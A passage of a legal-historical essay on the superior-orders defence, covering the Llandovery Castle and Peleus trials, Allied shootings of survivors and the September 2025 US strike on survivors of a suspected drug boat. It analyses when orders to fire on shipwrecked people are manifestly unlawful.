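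The qualification protects a subordinate when the law is difficult, but helps him less when the facts are. Stevenson's condition was that the order in fact involved killing survivors, and he did not separately advise that each man had to know there were people on or near the rafts. The omission made little difference to most of the accused, but such knowledge was the main issue for Schwender, who said he had fired only at wreckage. The reported advice did not require the officers to find that he was lying, though they may well have done so, as the prosecutor had urged.

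It is also uncertain whether Stevenson meant to replace the Leipzig test. "It must have been obvious" can mean that the accused did realise the order was unlawful. If even the dullest person would have seen this, the five defendants, who included a doctor and an engineer, presumably saw it too. On this reading, he drew the same inference as the Reichsgericht in more colourful language. His words can equally mean that a man is guilty if anyone of minimal intelligence would have seen the illegality, whether or not he saw it himself. The court gave no reasons, so nobody can tell which meaning its members adopted.

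The American judges in the Hostages case removed the ambiguity in 1948. They wrote that a subordinate has no wrongful intent if he did not know an order was illegal and "could not reasonably have been expected to know". Honest ignorance therefore no longer protected a man who should have known the order was illegal.

### The frightened and the slow-witted recipient

The difference matters most for a man who did not understand that the order was unlawful. Suppose a sailor of very limited intelligence believes that a commander can make any killing lawful by ordering it, and he shoots people clinging to a raft when ordered to. Under paragraph 47 he should be acquitted if the judges believe him, although they will probably be hard to convince. If the test is what an ordinary sailor would have recognised, he is guilty even if he is sincere, and his limitations can only reduce the sentence.

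Some men obey an order they know is criminal because they are afraid to refuse. They fail both tests and have to argue duress or ask for a lighter sentence. Others are so frightened that they act before it occurs to them that the order is criminal. A court applying the Leipzig test would acquit these men if panic had really prevented them from knowing. A court applying the objective test might also acquit them, if it compared them with an ordinary person who was equally frightened. Stevenson's phrase gives little support for that comparison, because he measured the order against a very low level of intelligence and said nothing about the recipient's state of mind.

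The Reichsgericht took emotion into account only in classing Patzig's crime as manslaughter, not in deciding what his subordinates knew. It treated Dithmar and Boldt as men who understood the order but lacked the resolve to refuse it.

An objective test can be more lenient than one based on actual knowledge. An officer trained in law may recognise that an order breaks an obscure rule that none of his colleagues has heard of. Paragraph 47 makes him punishable because he knew, but he would go free under a test based only on whether the illegality was obvious. Most modern versions of the rule, including Article 33 of the Rome Statute, therefore deny the defence both to people who knew the order was unlawful and to people who received a manifestly unlawful order. Under these versions the officer can be convicted, but so can a person who honestly did not understand that the order was unlawful.

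The strongest practical argument for the objective test is that actual knowledge is hard to prove. Anyone can claim not to have known, and a soldier who never thinks about his orders would do better under paragraph 47 than one who does. Lenz's objection was powerful evidence that he understood the order, but a man who felt the same doubt and kept quiet would have left no such evidence. The argument against the objective test is that criminal punishment normally requires some fault, and a man incapable of recognising the illegality may have none.

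### Leipzig as a precedent

The prosecutor in Hamburg quoted the *Llandovery Castle* judgment at length to argue both that firing on lifeboats is illegal and that a subordinate cannot rely on an order to do it. Stevenson told the officers that they could start from the Leipzig statement of principle. As far as he knew, nobody had ever challenged its accuracy.

The judgment had also influenced the other main authority in the case, the manual as amended in 1944. According to a footnote to the amendment, the old paragraph was discarded because it conflicted with the views of most writers and with the *Llandovery Castle* decision. The new manual and the Leipzig ruling were therefore less independent of each other than they seemed in court. The manual's other source was Lauterpacht's revision of Oppenheim's treatise, which it followed closely on this point and which Stevenson then repeated.

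The defence objected that the Reichsgericht was a national court applying German law, whereas the Hamburg court was applying international law. The objection fails for the rule about lifeboats, because the Reichsgericht had looked to international law to decide whether the killing was lawful. It has more force for obedience, since paragraph 47 was a German statute and bound no one outside Germany. But the defence could not easily rely on this, because Wegner had said that the accused could be convicted only under their own country's criminal law, and Pabst had invoked paragraph 47 for their benefit. If German law governed, it was natural to consult the Reichsgericht's reading of it.

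An obvious reply to the prosecutor was that the Reichsgericht had quashed the convictions in 1928. The United Nations War Crimes Commission's summary of the trial does not record anyone saying this. It may have omitted a remark, but Stevenson's claim that nobody had challenged the principle suggests that he had not heard of the acquittals. The Commission's notes of 1947 also treat the Llandovery Castle judgment as good authority. Wegner, a German professor of criminal law, came close to raising the point when he said that Germans had regarded the ruling as treason. He may not have known about the 1928 decision, which the judges took in closed session, or he may have thought that mentioning it would help little.

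If the convictions were quashed because Patzig alone was responsible, as reported, the later panel rejected the earlier court's conclusion on obedience but left the rule about lifeboats untouched. The quashing would therefore have damaged only half of the prosecution's use of the case. The defence could have told the judges that Germany's highest court had finally cleared the men who obeyed. It could also have argued that a German sailor who knew the whole story would have learned that such men went free and received compensation. Neither point would have bound a British court, and a secret acquittal carries less weight than a reasoned public judgment, but the quashing would still have helped the defence more than the *Caroline*.

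In the Einsatzgruppen case, the Nuernberg Military Tribunal called the 1921 Llandovery Castle ruling a "very telling precedent" and used it against men who had shot civilians as they stood over their own graves. The judges contrasted these men with Tennyson's Light Brigade, who obeyed an order that exposed them to enemy fire. Soldiers have an honourable tradition of not questioning orders that endanger themselves, but the judges saw no reason to extend it to orders to shoot unarmed people.

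### Whether custom ever excuses obedience to a war crime

Lawyers still disagree about the rule that these cases support. Paola Gaeta (1999), in *The Defence of Superior Orders*, argued that under customary law, obedience never excuses a war crime and can only reduce the punishment. The statutes of the international tribunals, from Nuremberg to Yugoslavia and Rwanda, all exclude the defence. In her view, national judgments that seem to allow it are weaker evidence than they look, because most of them involved manifestly unlawful orders and the accused would have been convicted under either rule. She concluded that Article 33 of the Rome Statute departs from custom without good reason, because the war crimes listed in the Statute are so plainly criminal that no subordinate needs a defence of not having recognised them.

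The Leipzig and Hamburg trials fit her account fairly well. The Reichsgericht was interpreting a German statute, so its remarks about a subordinate's right to trust his orders are not clear evidence of an international rule. Stevenson's remark about difficult orders concerned a situation he thought the court did not face. The Hostages judgment states the conditional rule but then says the defendants could use the plea only in mitigation, so both sides can quote it.

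Leslie Green considered the conditional rule to be customary law, and so did Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck (2005) in *Customary International Humanitarian Law*, the study they edited for the Red Cross. Defenders of this view can apply Gaeta's point about national judgments to her own evidence, the statutes of the international tribunals. Those tribunals were set up to deal with atrocities, and a conditional defence would have acquitted few of their defendants, so the statutes show little about how states would treat a soldier who made an understandable mistake. Yoram Dinstein takes a middle position, that an order is never a defence in itself but can help to show that the accused lacked a guilty mind. The Leipzig judges read paragraph 47 in much the same way.

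Gaeta's claim that all the listed crimes are plainly unlawful is the weakest part of her case. The Rome Statute's list includes launching an attack knowing that the harm to civilians will be clearly excessive compared with the military advantage. A gunner who receives coordinates usually cannot assess either the harm or the advantage. Her claim is far more convincing for an order to shoot people who are visibly helpless in the water. A subordinate who obeys that order and understands what he sees would be guilty under both rules.

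## Which features made the orders manifestly unlawful

To be manifestly unlawful, an order must be unlawful and its recipient must be able to see that it is. Lawyers in both trials used the same evidence for both points without separating them, and some of it was relevant to neither. One way to sort the evidence is to imagine the same night with one feature removed. If the shooting would then have been lawful, that feature was part of what made it unlawful. If the shooting would still have been a crime, but the men could more easily claim that they had not recognised it as one, the feature was evidence of knowledge. If removing the feature would affect neither the lawfulness of the shooting nor the strength of that claim, the feature was incidental. Neither court listed the features that made the orders manifestly unlawful, so any list is a reconstruction.

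### The facts that made the shooting unlawful

Both shootings were crimes because the people in the boats or on the rafts were in peril and doing nothing hostile, and the men on the submarine aimed at them or at whatever was keeping them afloat.

The orders were manifestly unlawful because the targets were people, those people were not fighting, and the killing was deliberate. Schwender, one of Eck's men, said he had fired only at wreckage, which would have been a complete defence if nobody had been on or near it. If someone in a lifeboat had opened fire with a rifle, the submarine could have fired back. If U-86 had hit a lifeboat by accident while shelling a destroyer, the killing would not have been deliberate, and the Leipzig judges would have had to consider how careful the gunners had been.

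The aim has to cover rafts as well as people, because otherwise Eck's claim that he was shooting at rafts would have been a defence. A man who loses his raft in mid-Atlantic will almost certainly die. Hoffmann's lawyer, Pabst, asked the court to consider whether there had been direct intent, carelessness, or what German lawyers call *dolus eventualis*, which means that the accused foresees a death and accepts it. Eck had admitted he knew the survivors would die from his shooting, so he had at least *dolus eventualis*, whatever he was aiming at.

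Failing to rescue survivors is not on the list. The difference between that and killing them came up when a British court tried Karl-Heinz Moehle, the staff officer who had briefed about 300 submarine commanders on the 1942 order against rescue. According to *Trial of Karl-Heinz Moehle*, the prosecution argued that a commander who has sunk a ship must save the crew if he can. The lawyers could disagree about how far that duty went, but the order was, in the report's words, "clearly illegal" if it was an order to kill survivors.

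The illegality could be obvious to a sailor on deck because he could check all three facts by looking and listening. He did not have to know which treaty applied, what the attack was meant to achieve or how many deaths that aim would justify.

### The evidence of what the men knew

Most of the memorable details in the two cases are only evidence of what the accused knew. A subordinate could have recognised what he was being asked to do from the details that came before the first shot, but those that came afterwards could help only a court.

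In both cases officers questioned survivors before the shooting. This was the most useful evidence of what the officers knew because it ruled out a mistake about who was in the water, and the Leipzig judges expressly relied on it. But the shooting would have been just as unlawful if nobody had spoken to the survivors, and on U-852 the shouts, whistles and small lights would still have shown that people were there.

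Patzig sent his crew below and kept only his two watch officers and his best gunner on deck. This suggests he wanted few witnesses, and Dithmar and Boldt almost certainly noticed it. Eck did nothing similar, and five members of his crew could later testify to what they had seen. The court still convicted him and his co-defendants, so an order can be recognisably criminal even if the commander doesn't try to hide it.

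Lenz's objection proves that he recognised the order as wrong. It is weaker evidence against the others, since nobody showed that Schwender or Hoffmann had heard it, but it means that a man on the same submarine, with much the same information, could reach that conclusion before the firing began.

The United Nations War Crimes Commission's *The Dostler Case* (1949) describes a similar event on land. In March 1944 General Anton Dostler ordered his troops in Italy to shoot 15 captured American soldiers without trial. Like Lenz, officers under his command had serious doubts about the order. They telephoned twice during the night to try to change the decision, but their brigade carried out the execution in the morning. A man's obedience is therefore poor evidence that he saw nothing wrong with an order.

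Defendants who had time to think find it harder to plead panic. According to the Morning Post, Patzig spent about an hour looking for proof against the hospital ship before he decided to remove the traces. Eck's men had most of five hours to think. A sailor who fired within seconds of the same order would have committed the same crime, but a court might more readily believe that he had not understood what he was doing.

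Patzig extracted the promises of silence and falsified the chart only after the last shell was fired, so neither act could have warned Dithmar or Boldt when they received the order. The promises did not keep the secret, since the Morning Post's correspondent heard that the story was soon circulating in naval clubs in German ports. No report mentions Eck asking for silence.

A prosecutor could lose any one of these items and still have a case, but he would need at least one, because a subordinate must have some way of learning the facts. A gunner inside a turret who receives only a bearing and a range may be firing at a lifeboat without knowing it. His order is as unlawful as Patzig's, but it is not manifestly unlawful to him.

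| Feature | What it contributes | *Llandovery Castle*, 1918 | *Peleus*, 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in peril on the water | Makes the shooting unlawful | Yes, in lifeboats | Yes, on rafts and wreckage |
| No hostile act by them | Makes the shooting unlawful | None reported | None reported |
| Fire aimed at them or at what kept them afloat | Makes the shooting unlawful | Yes; the court inferred it | Yes; Eck admitted firing at the rafts |
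| Survivors questioned first | Evidence of knowledge | Yes | Yes |
| Crew sent below before the firing | Evidence of knowledge | Yes | No |
| A colleague's objection | Evidence of knowledge | Only to the torpedoing | Yes, from Lenz |
| Time to reflect | Evidence of knowledge | About an hour before the decision | Up to five hours of firing |
| No official directive to fire on survivors | Evidence of knowledge | None existed | None; the 1942 order barred only rescue |
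| Silence demanded or records falsified | Evidence of knowledge, but only after the firing | Both | Neither reported |
| Hospital ship's markings | Incidental | Yes | No |
| Sinking of the ship unlawful in itself | Incidental | Yes, but not charged | Not charged |
| A doctor among those who fired | Incidental | No | Yes |

Incidental features don't decide whether a sailor may shoot at people in the water, but they may still matter to a historian or to a judge passing sentence. Patzig would probably have had no reason to shell the boats if he had sunk an ordinary freighter instead of a hospital ship, and the prosecutor in Hamburg thought Weisspfennig's conduct was worse because he was a doctor.

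### The hospital ship's markings and the Dover Castle

An order to kill shipwrecked survivors can be obviously criminal even when their ship was not a hospital ship like the *Llandovery Castle*. The *Peleus* was an ordinary freighter, and the five convictions in that case rested entirely on what happened to its crew after it sank.

The *Dover Castle* case shows that the markings were not sufficient either. On 26 May 1917 Karl Neumann sighted two hospital ships off the Algerian coast, escorted by two destroyers. The weather was clear and he recognised their markings. He followed them for about five hours, and at about six in the evening he torpedoed the *Dover Castle* from about 200 metres, killing at least six men. He told the court that he had to dive because a destroyer was about to ram him. When he surfaced, the destroyers had taken off the people on board and were making for the coast.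 He then sank the drifting ship with a second torpedo.

Neumann attacked a vessel that he knew to be a hospital ship, but the Reichsgericht acquitted him on 4 June 1921 because he had acted on the Admiralty's order. He testified that the ships had been steering a zigzag course outside the channel that Germany had left open to them. He was convinced that they carried munitions, partly because the *Dover Castle* sank with a loud explosion, but he could not prove it.

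Neumann's acquittal does not mean that hospital ships had lost their protection. The public prosecutor had argued that the Hague Convention covered only ships carrying men wounded at sea, and so did not protect ships carrying soldiers wounded on land. Hansard (1921) records the British Solicitor General saying, three weeks after the verdict, that the court had not accepted this argument. In its later *Llandovery Castle* judgment, the same court took the opposite view from the prosecutor, noting that both governments read the Convention as protecting such ships. A semi-official statement from Berlin also said that the Neumann trial had not decided whether the Admiralty's order was legal. According to a press report of the oral ruling, however, the presiding judge said there was not the slightest doubt that the orders were justified. He may have meant only that Neumann was justified in relying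 on them.

The United Nations War Crimes Commission understood the court to have held that Neumann was entitled to regard the sinking as a legitimate reprisal. A reprisal is a normally unlawful act that a state commits to make its enemy stop breaking the law. Neumann knew from the markings that he would normally have to spare the ship, but his government told him that this was an exception, and he had no obvious way to check whether it was right.

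Neumann's case differed from the *Llandovery Castle* case in two ways. He had a directive, which the officers of U-86 lacked. He also fired at a ship, which the people on board had left by the time he finished it off, whereas the U-86 officers fired at the lifeboats themselves. The two verdicts therefore do not show how the court would have ruled if the Admiralty had ordered its commanders to shell lifeboats and called that a reprisal.

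Such an order would have been harder to recognise as criminal than Patzig's, at least before 1949. The British lawyer Hersch Lauterpacht wrote in 1944 that nobody can claim not to know that killing prisoners is forbidden, but he accepted that a case is more complicated when the order presents the killing as a reprisal for similar killings by the enemy. Dostler's lawyers made a similar argument. Hitler had ordered German troops to wipe out Allied commandos, and his order presented this as a response to illegal Allied methods. The American military commission sentenced Dostler to death. The report of the trial noted that the 1929 Convention on prisoners of war had expressly banned reprisals against prisoners, so the *Dover Castle* decision had lost "even such little persuasive authority" as it once had.

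That reply applied to prisoners, but people on a raft were not yet prisoners. The first express prohibition of reprisals against the shipwrecked came in 1949, in Article 47 of the Second Geneva Convention. In 1944, a sailor with a government directive calling the shooting a reprisal might have had a credible argument that he could not tell it was unlawful. Nobody on U-852 had such a directive. Eck hinted at retaliation when he spoke over the loudspeaker about German families dying in air raids, but he was explaining a decision that he said was his own.

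### Firing while a crew is leaving its ship

In both submarine cases the fighting was plainly over, because the ship had sunk and its crew had no gun to return to. It is much harder to tell whether people are still taking part in the fighting when their ship is afloat, armed and under fire. A British court in Hamburg faced this question in May 1947, when it tried Helmuth von Ruchteschell. He had commanded German armed raiders, surface warships that attacked merchant ships, from 1940 to 1942.

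The report *Trial of Helmuth von Ruchteschell* covers five charges arising from attacks on four ships. Two charges were for continuing to fire after a ship had surrendered, two were for leaving survivors without providing for their safety, and one was for firing on survivors on life-rafts. The prosecution did not charge von Ruchteschell with attacking without warning.

Von Ruchteschell's raider attacked the *Davisian*, a British merchant ship, in daylight on 10 July 1940. According to the prosecution, the ship's captain stopped the engines and acknowledged the raider's signal not to use the radio. The raider kept firing for another 15 minutes and wounded eight or ten men who were trying to abandon ship. Von Ruchteschell's log recorded that he had seen a few men running aft towards the gun, fired on it, and then watched them go back to the boats. The judge advocate asked the court to consider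 whether the men had been sheltering from his fire. The raider had crossed to the other side of the ship and was spraying the deck to hurry them into the boats, so they might naturally have run. The court convicted von Ruchteschell.

The court acquitted him over the *Empire Dawn*, which he attacked at night in September 1942. The prosecution alleged that his fire had cut the ropes of a lifeboat, which fell into the sea, killing several men. But the ship had kept moving and had not switched on its lights. Its captain said he had signalled with a torch that he was abandoning ship, but with the bridge on fire behind him, the raider's gunners may not have been able to see it.

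The two verdicts fit the evidence of the expert witnesses, a British captain and a former German vice-admiral, who largely agreed on how a ship surrenders. It stops its engines and answers any signal. Its crew leave the guns alone, gather amidships and take to the boats. By day it may hoist a white flag, and at night it puts on all its lights. These signs show an attacker that the crew have stopped fighting, but a gunner may miss them, especially in the dark. An order to keep firing on a ship whose crew are lowering boats can therefore be unlawful without being obviously unlawful to everyone who carries it out.

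The judge advocate's advice also kept commanders from exploiting that uncertainty. The court could convict von Ruchteschell even if no signal had reached the raider, provided that he had deliberately or recklessly made it impossible for the ship to send one. Eck's claim that he saw nobody on the rafts would fail by similar reasoning. The men were lying flat because they were under fire, and an attacker should not benefit from having driven his victims out of sight.

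The charge closest to the *Peleus* concerned the *Anglo-Saxon*, a British ship that von Ruchteschell sank on the night of 21 August 1940. Two survivors reached land after 70 days in a boat. One of them swore that the raider had fired on his party after they had left the ship. The defence answered that the guns had fired over the boats and that ricochets from the ship could have given a false impression. The witness could not come to Hamburg. On the ninth day the prosecutor said he would not press so grave a charge on one man's uncorroborated statement, and the court acquitted von Ruchteschell of it.

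The charge against von Ruchteschell failed because nobody had proved where he was aiming, which is one of the three facts on which the illegality depends. Its failure does not imply that the officers regarded firing on survivors as lawful. The survivors of the *Peleus* were also absent from their trial, but in that case members of the submarine's crew had described the shooting and the accused had admitted most of it.

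He was convicted of failing to provide for the survivors of the *Anglo-Saxon* and of the *Beaulieu*, a Norwegian tanker he sank some 1,200 miles from land. The *Beaulieu* had stopped and switched on its lights, and he could see about 18 or 20 men in a boat, but he fired on the deck again. He wrote in his log that there was much in the procedure his crew had not understood, and that he had to explain to them why they were taking no more prisoners. Eck had also felt the need to explain himself to his men. The reviewing officer did not confirm the conviction over the *Beaulieu* and reduced the sentence from ten years to seven.

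### Allied crews who shot survivors

The best argument against calling the rule obvious is that British, American and Australian servicemen also shot at men in the water during the Second World War, and no court tried them. If experienced officers gave such orders and reported them openly, perhaps the illegality was less plain to sailors than the courts assumed.

Lieutenant Commander Anthony Miers had commanded the British submarine HMS *Torbay* since November 1940, according to *HMS Torbay (N 79)*, a page in an online register of Allied warships. In July 1941 the submarine attacked small vessels carrying German soldiers near Crete. Miers openly reported that he had machine-gunned soldiers in a rubber raft to stop them getting back to their ship. Admiral Max Horton, who commanded Britain's submarines, was worried and wrote to the Admiralty that, as far as he knew, the enemy had not made a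 habit of firing on men in the water or on rafts, but might now feel justified in doing so. The Admiralty told Miers not to repeat what he had done. He later received the Victoria Cross for a different patrol and retired as a rear admiral.

The American submarine *Wahoo* torpedoed the Japanese transport *Buyo Maru* north of New Guinea on 26 January 1943. Its commander, Dudley Morton, stayed in the area to recharge the submarine's batteries. He estimated that almost 10,000 Japanese troops were in the water, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Commander William Earl Fanin, Class of 1945, Capstone Essay Contest* (2003). The *Wahoo* then opened fire on about 20 lifeboats and on men in the sea. *U-Boat Shoots Shipwreck Survivors*, an article that compares the incident with the *Peleus*, reports that the firing lasted 20 minutes and involved a four-inch deck gun, two 20-millimetre guns, rifles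 and pistols. Morton's executive officer, Richard O'Kane, maintained that the survivors had fired first.

Morton was badly wrong about who was in the water. The ship had been carrying 1,126 men, of whom 491 were Indian prisoners of war who had fought for the Allies. Morton would therefore have wanted to rescue more than four in ten of those aboard. NavSource, a website on American naval history, estimates that the shooting killed 200 to 300 people. It also infers from Morton's Navy Cross that the navy approved of what he had done. That inference is weak, because the damage he did to enemy shipping on the same patrol was ample reason for the award.

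The largest of these shootings followed the Battle of the Bismarck Sea in March 1943. Japan had sent eight transports and eight destroyers to New Guinea with nearly 7,000 soldiers. American and Australian aircraft sank all the transports and four of the destroyers. Over the following days, aircraft and American torpedo boats machine-gunned survivors in lifeboats, on rafts and in the sea. Nearly 3,000 Japanese died in total, but nobody knows how many of them were killed after their ships sank. Some airmen wanted revenge because Japanese fighters had shot at the crew of an American bomber as they parachuted down, while others found the shootings sickening.

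### Whether troops near the shore are different

The usual justification for the *Wahoo* and Bismarck Sea shootings is that the men in the water were soldiers on their way to battle. According to NavSource, Morton reasoned that the troops would have been rescued by other ships and then fought the Allies in New Guinea. Samuel Eliot Morison, the American navy's wartime historian, called the Bismarck Sea shootings a grisly task but a military necessity, because Japanese soldiers did not surrender and could have swum ashore to join the garrison at Lae.

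This argument has some force. On land, an army may attack enemy soldiers who are retreating or moving to a new position, even if they are not firing. Armed men rowing in good order towards a beach held by their own side look much like a landing party, which is a lawful target. An aircraft cannot take prisoners, and a submarine has no room for a thousand of them. If the soldiers reached the shore, Allied infantry might have had to fight them within days.

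The argument for firing on survivors is strongest when armed soldiers are using their boats to continue a military movement, since they have arguably not stopped taking part in the fighting. It fails for men clinging to debris, who are in peril and cannot harm anyone, even if they are soldiers who may fight again. Attackers in the Bismarck Sea fired on people in both situations.

States later rejected similar reasoning about airmen. Article 42 of Additional Protocol I forbids attacks on people parachuting from an aircraft in distress, even though many will land among their own forces and fly again. An airman who lands in enemy territory must get a chance to surrender unless he is clearly committing a hostile act. The rule did not exist in this form in 1943, so it does not prove what the law was then. But it shows that when states considered the argument, they chose to protect people who were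 temporarily helpless.

The argument also extends too far. A defence lawyer at Leipzig said in his closing speech that it had been necessary to destroy the people in the lifeboats, because otherwise they would have got home and rejoined the war against Germany. This was the closest anyone at that trial came to pleading necessity, although he did not claim that the boats endangered U-86. He was talking about merchant seamen, doctors and possibly nurses, hundreds of miles from any battlefield. If future usefulness to the enemy justified killing them, it would justify killing almost anyone in a lifeboat in wartime.

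### Whether the Allied shootings make the rule less obvious

It is fair to criticise the victors for trying Eck while giving medals to Morton. But this selective prosecution does not show that Eck's subordinates had difficulty recognising their order as unlawful, because people can know that an act is illegal even when most who commit it go unpunished.

Non-prosecution could matter if it reflected a general belief that the shooting was lawful. One test comes from *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), in which the International Court of Justice held that a state that breaks a rule but defends itself by appealing to an exception confirms the rule more than it weakens it. O'Kane appealed to an exception when he said that the survivors had fired first, since people who do that lose their protection. If he had thought that anyone in the water was a lawful target, he would not have needed to claim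 that they had fired. Morison's appeal to military necessity likewise implies that the killing needed a special reason.

Admiral Horton's letter is even better evidence, because he wrote it at the time and about his own side. He recognised that Miers had done something the Germans were not known to do, and he expected them to treat it as grounds for retaliation. He would have had no reason to warn of this if he had thought such shootings were normal.

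Unlike Patzig, who falsified his records, Miers put the shooting in an official report. He may not have thought it was wrong, or he may have thought it was wrong but expected no punishment, and his report does not show which. Because a capable officer may have sincerely misjudged the rule, the Leipzig judges' phrase "universally known to everybody" was probably too strong. An order can be manifestly unlawful even if some officers disagree, but when several confidently do, a court should be more cautious about assuming what a particular sailor knew.

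People obey orders they recognise as wrong out of loyalty, fear, anger or habit. Lenz objected to Eck's order but later fired a machine gun himself, and some of the airmen over the Bismarck Sea carried on despite their disgust. The number of Allied servicemen who obeyed is therefore only an upper limit on the number who failed to recognise their orders as unlawful.

The Allied cases also differ from the two German ones on the most important facts. In the Pacific, attackers could argue that some survivors were armed troops still trying to reach the battle, and O'Kane claimed that survivors were shooting. A subordinate who believed this had reason to think the people in the boats were still fighting. A court trying Morton would have had to decide whether anyone had fired on the *Wahoo*, and whether that could justify shooting at all the other boats and at men in the sea. Eck never claimed that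 anyone on the rafts had fired at him, and the people in the *Llandovery Castle*'s boats had let Patzig's men question them and then tried to sail away.

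## The 2 September 2025 boat strike and the argument that wreckage was the target

Eck's argument about wreckage came up again in 2025. On 2 September, American special operations forces fired a missile at a speedboat in the Caribbean they suspected of carrying cocaine. About 40 minutes later they fired again and killed two survivors clinging to the overturned hull. Officials defended the second strike partly by saying that the target was the boat and its cargo, and military lawyers replied by citing the trials in Leipzig and Hamburg.

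### The two strikes

The boat left San Juan de Unare, on the Venezuelan coast, late on 1 September with 11 people aboard. According to *Top Pentagon Official Admits Boat Strike May Have Killed Victims* (Turse, 2026), the American plane that followed it looked civilian and carried its weapons inside the fuselage. The plane flew low enough to alarm the people on the boat, who turned back towards Venezuela. Admiral Frank Bradley, then head of the Joint Special Operations Command, led the mission. Officers at the command's operations centre in North Carolina could see the men on the boat clearly on live video.

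Bradley consulted his senior legal adviser, Colonel Cara Hamaguchi, and ordered the attack. The first missile killed nine people. The other two pulled themselves onto a piece of the hull and drifted with the current. The second missile came 41 minutes later according to Just Security's *The Law on Targeting Shipwrecked Drug Traffickers*, or roughly 45 minutes later according to Turse (2026), in *The U.S. Has Killed 227 Civilians in Boat Strikes*. Bradley asked Hamaguchi for advice again during that time, as Turse (2025) reported in *U.S. Military Killed Boat Strike Survivors for Not Surrendering Correctly*. The second missile killed both men, and two more sank the wreckage.

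### Who ordered what

Bradley told lawmakers that he ordered the second strike, according to WPLG Local 10's *Navy admiral says Hegseth didn't issue 'kill' order before secondary attack* (2025). The dispute is about what Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, had told him beforehand. An anonymous source told The Washington Post that Hegseth's spoken order was "to kill everybody", and the paper's sources said that Bradley fired again to comply. Hegseth denied the report. CBS News reported that Tom Cotton, the senior Republican on the Senate Intelligence Committee, and Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on its House counterpart, both said after a classified briefing that Bradley had denied receiving an order to leave no survivors. Cotton called the denial "very clear" (Deseret News, 2025).

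Representative Adam Smith, a Democrat, summed up the order differently: "Destroy the drugs, kill the 11 people on the boat." This may be compatible with Bradley's denial, because an order to kill everyone on a moving boat leaves open what to do about survivors, and Bradley may have been denying only that he was told to kill them.

The New York Times reported that Hegseth had approved a plan for survivors in advance. According to the report, as quoted in Raw Story's *'Ludicrous'*, the military would try to rescue people who seemed helpless and shipwrecked, but would attack them again if they did something the government considered hostile, such as communicating with suspected cartel members. If this is accurate, the planners knew the rule about shipwrecked people, and Bradley had to decide whether it applied to these two men.

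Hegseth said that he watched the first strike live, left for another meeting and learned about the rest a couple of hours later. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quotes him as saying that Bradley was right to "sink the boat and eliminate the threat".

### What the video is said to show

The Pentagon showed lawmakers the video in December 2025 but did not release it to the public. Members of Congress were still demanding an unedited copy in June 2026 (Toropin, 2026, *US strike on an alleged drug boat kills 2, leaves 6 survivors*).

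The lawmakers who saw the video disagreed about what the men were doing. Smith saw two shirtless people clinging to the bow of a capsized boat that could no longer move. In remarks broadcast by PBS News Hour, Cotton told reporters that he saw two survivors trying to turn over a boat loaded with drugs "so they could stay in the fight". Both may have been describing the same movements, since anyone stranded on an upturned hull has good reason to try to right it. The Washington Post headline *Video shows second strike hit before survivors could flip naro-boat, lawmakers say* indicates that the survivors had not righted the boat when the second strike hit.

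The men were also waving. One source told CBS News that they could have been calling for help or trying to wave off another strike (*Survivors of Sept. 2 boat strike were waving before second attack*). Neither would be a hostile act.

Bradley told lawmakers that the two survivors did not appear to have communication devices, according to a CNN report relayed by Newswav. Officials had argued for days that the men could have called other traffickers. Republicans also accepted an account that a rescue boat was approaching. Even if that is true, it would do little to justify attacking the men, because shipwrecked people remain protected while someone is rescuing them.

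### What official inquiries found

In August 2026 a Pentagon report on civilian casualties stated that the boat strikes had killed no civilians, according to *Total Whitewash* (Turse, 2026). The Pentagon presumably counted everyone aboard as an enemy fighter. That is hard to reconcile with a closed briefing in which a senior officer on the Joint Staff reportedly said that some of the 11 people may have been victims of human trafficking. Classifying them all as fighters also doesn't settle the question of the survivors, because fighters can be shipwrecked too.

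In September Ben Saul, the United Nations special rapporteur on counterterrorism and human rights, found reasonable grounds to believe that the strikes were murders under international law. He also thought the whole campaign could amount to crimes against humanity (Campbell, 2026, *UN report says drug boat strikes are war crimes*), and his report called on the United States to prosecute those responsible (Zhang, 2026, *UN Report Finds US Boat Strikes Violate International Law*). A special rapporteur is an independent expert and cannot bind a government or convict anyone. The administration maintains that all the strikes are lawful. By the end of November 2026 the strikes had killed at least 249 people, counting the missing. Bradley has since become head of Special Operations Command.

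### The wreck and the cocaine as the target

Bradley reportedly said he ordered the second strike because the wreckage was still afloat and still held cocaine. The legal basis appears to be a classified Justice Department opinion. According to Turse, it treats drugs as lawful military targets because they earn money for cartels that the administration says the United States is at war with. On this view, the deaths of the two men were incidental to an attack on an object. The law of war allows incidental deaths if they are not excessive compared with the military advantage and the attacker took feasible precautions to avoid them.

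This argument is in one respect better than Eck's. Eck had no theory under which a raft was a military objective, so he had to plead necessity. Bradley does not need that plea if the cocaine was a lawful target. The third and fourth missiles also give the official account some support, because the two men were already dead when they were fired. That support is limited, because these missiles followed so quickly that the crew may not have checked what the second had done.

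Bradley's position is worse than Eck's in another respect. Eck claimed that he saw nobody on the rafts when he opened fire. Bradley's staff had the two men on video for most of an hour, so Bradley could only say that he accepted their deaths.

Just Security disputes that the cocaine was a lawful target. A military objective has to contribute effectively to military action, and drug money enriches criminals who are not using it to fight American forces. The article adds that even if the drugs did qualify, destroying what might remain of them on a disabled boat was worth less than two lives. The military could also have dropped a raft and let the men get away from the hull before firing. This last point is the hardest to answer because, even on the official account of the target, the men did not have to be on the hull when the missile hit.

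Killing the two survivors also removed the people best able to say what the boat was carrying and who was on it. No evidence shows that anyone ordered their deaths for that reason, and the government announced the first strike and released footage of it.

### The survivors as the target

Officials also argued that the men themselves could be attacked. According to the Washington Post's sources, Bradley said on a secure conference call that the men were still legitimate targets because they could theoretically call other traffickers to collect them and the cargo. CNN's sources said he reasoned that they might float to safety, be rescued and go back to trafficking.

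This argument does not fit well with the first. If the men were lawful targets, there was no need to describe their deaths as incidental. Lawyers often plead alternatives, but these two arguments depend on different facts, and the second holds only if the men were able to do something hostile.

Dan Maurer, a retired Army lawyer, rejected the point about communications in an interview quoted in AlterNet's *Ex-JAG officer reveals how Trump's Pentagon officials breached 'red line'*. In his view, a shipwrecked person who contacts his own organisation is calling for rescue, and becomes a target only if he poses a threat. Otherwise an enemy could shoot any pilot who came down in the sea with a working radio.

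The argument about future trafficking is the same one Morton made about the troops in the water off New Guinea, but it has a weaker connection to any battle. Just Security objects that ocean currents could carry any survivor, including an American one, back to where he might fight again. It also quotes the commentary to the San Remo Manual, which calls a survivor's fitness to return to hostilities irrelevant.

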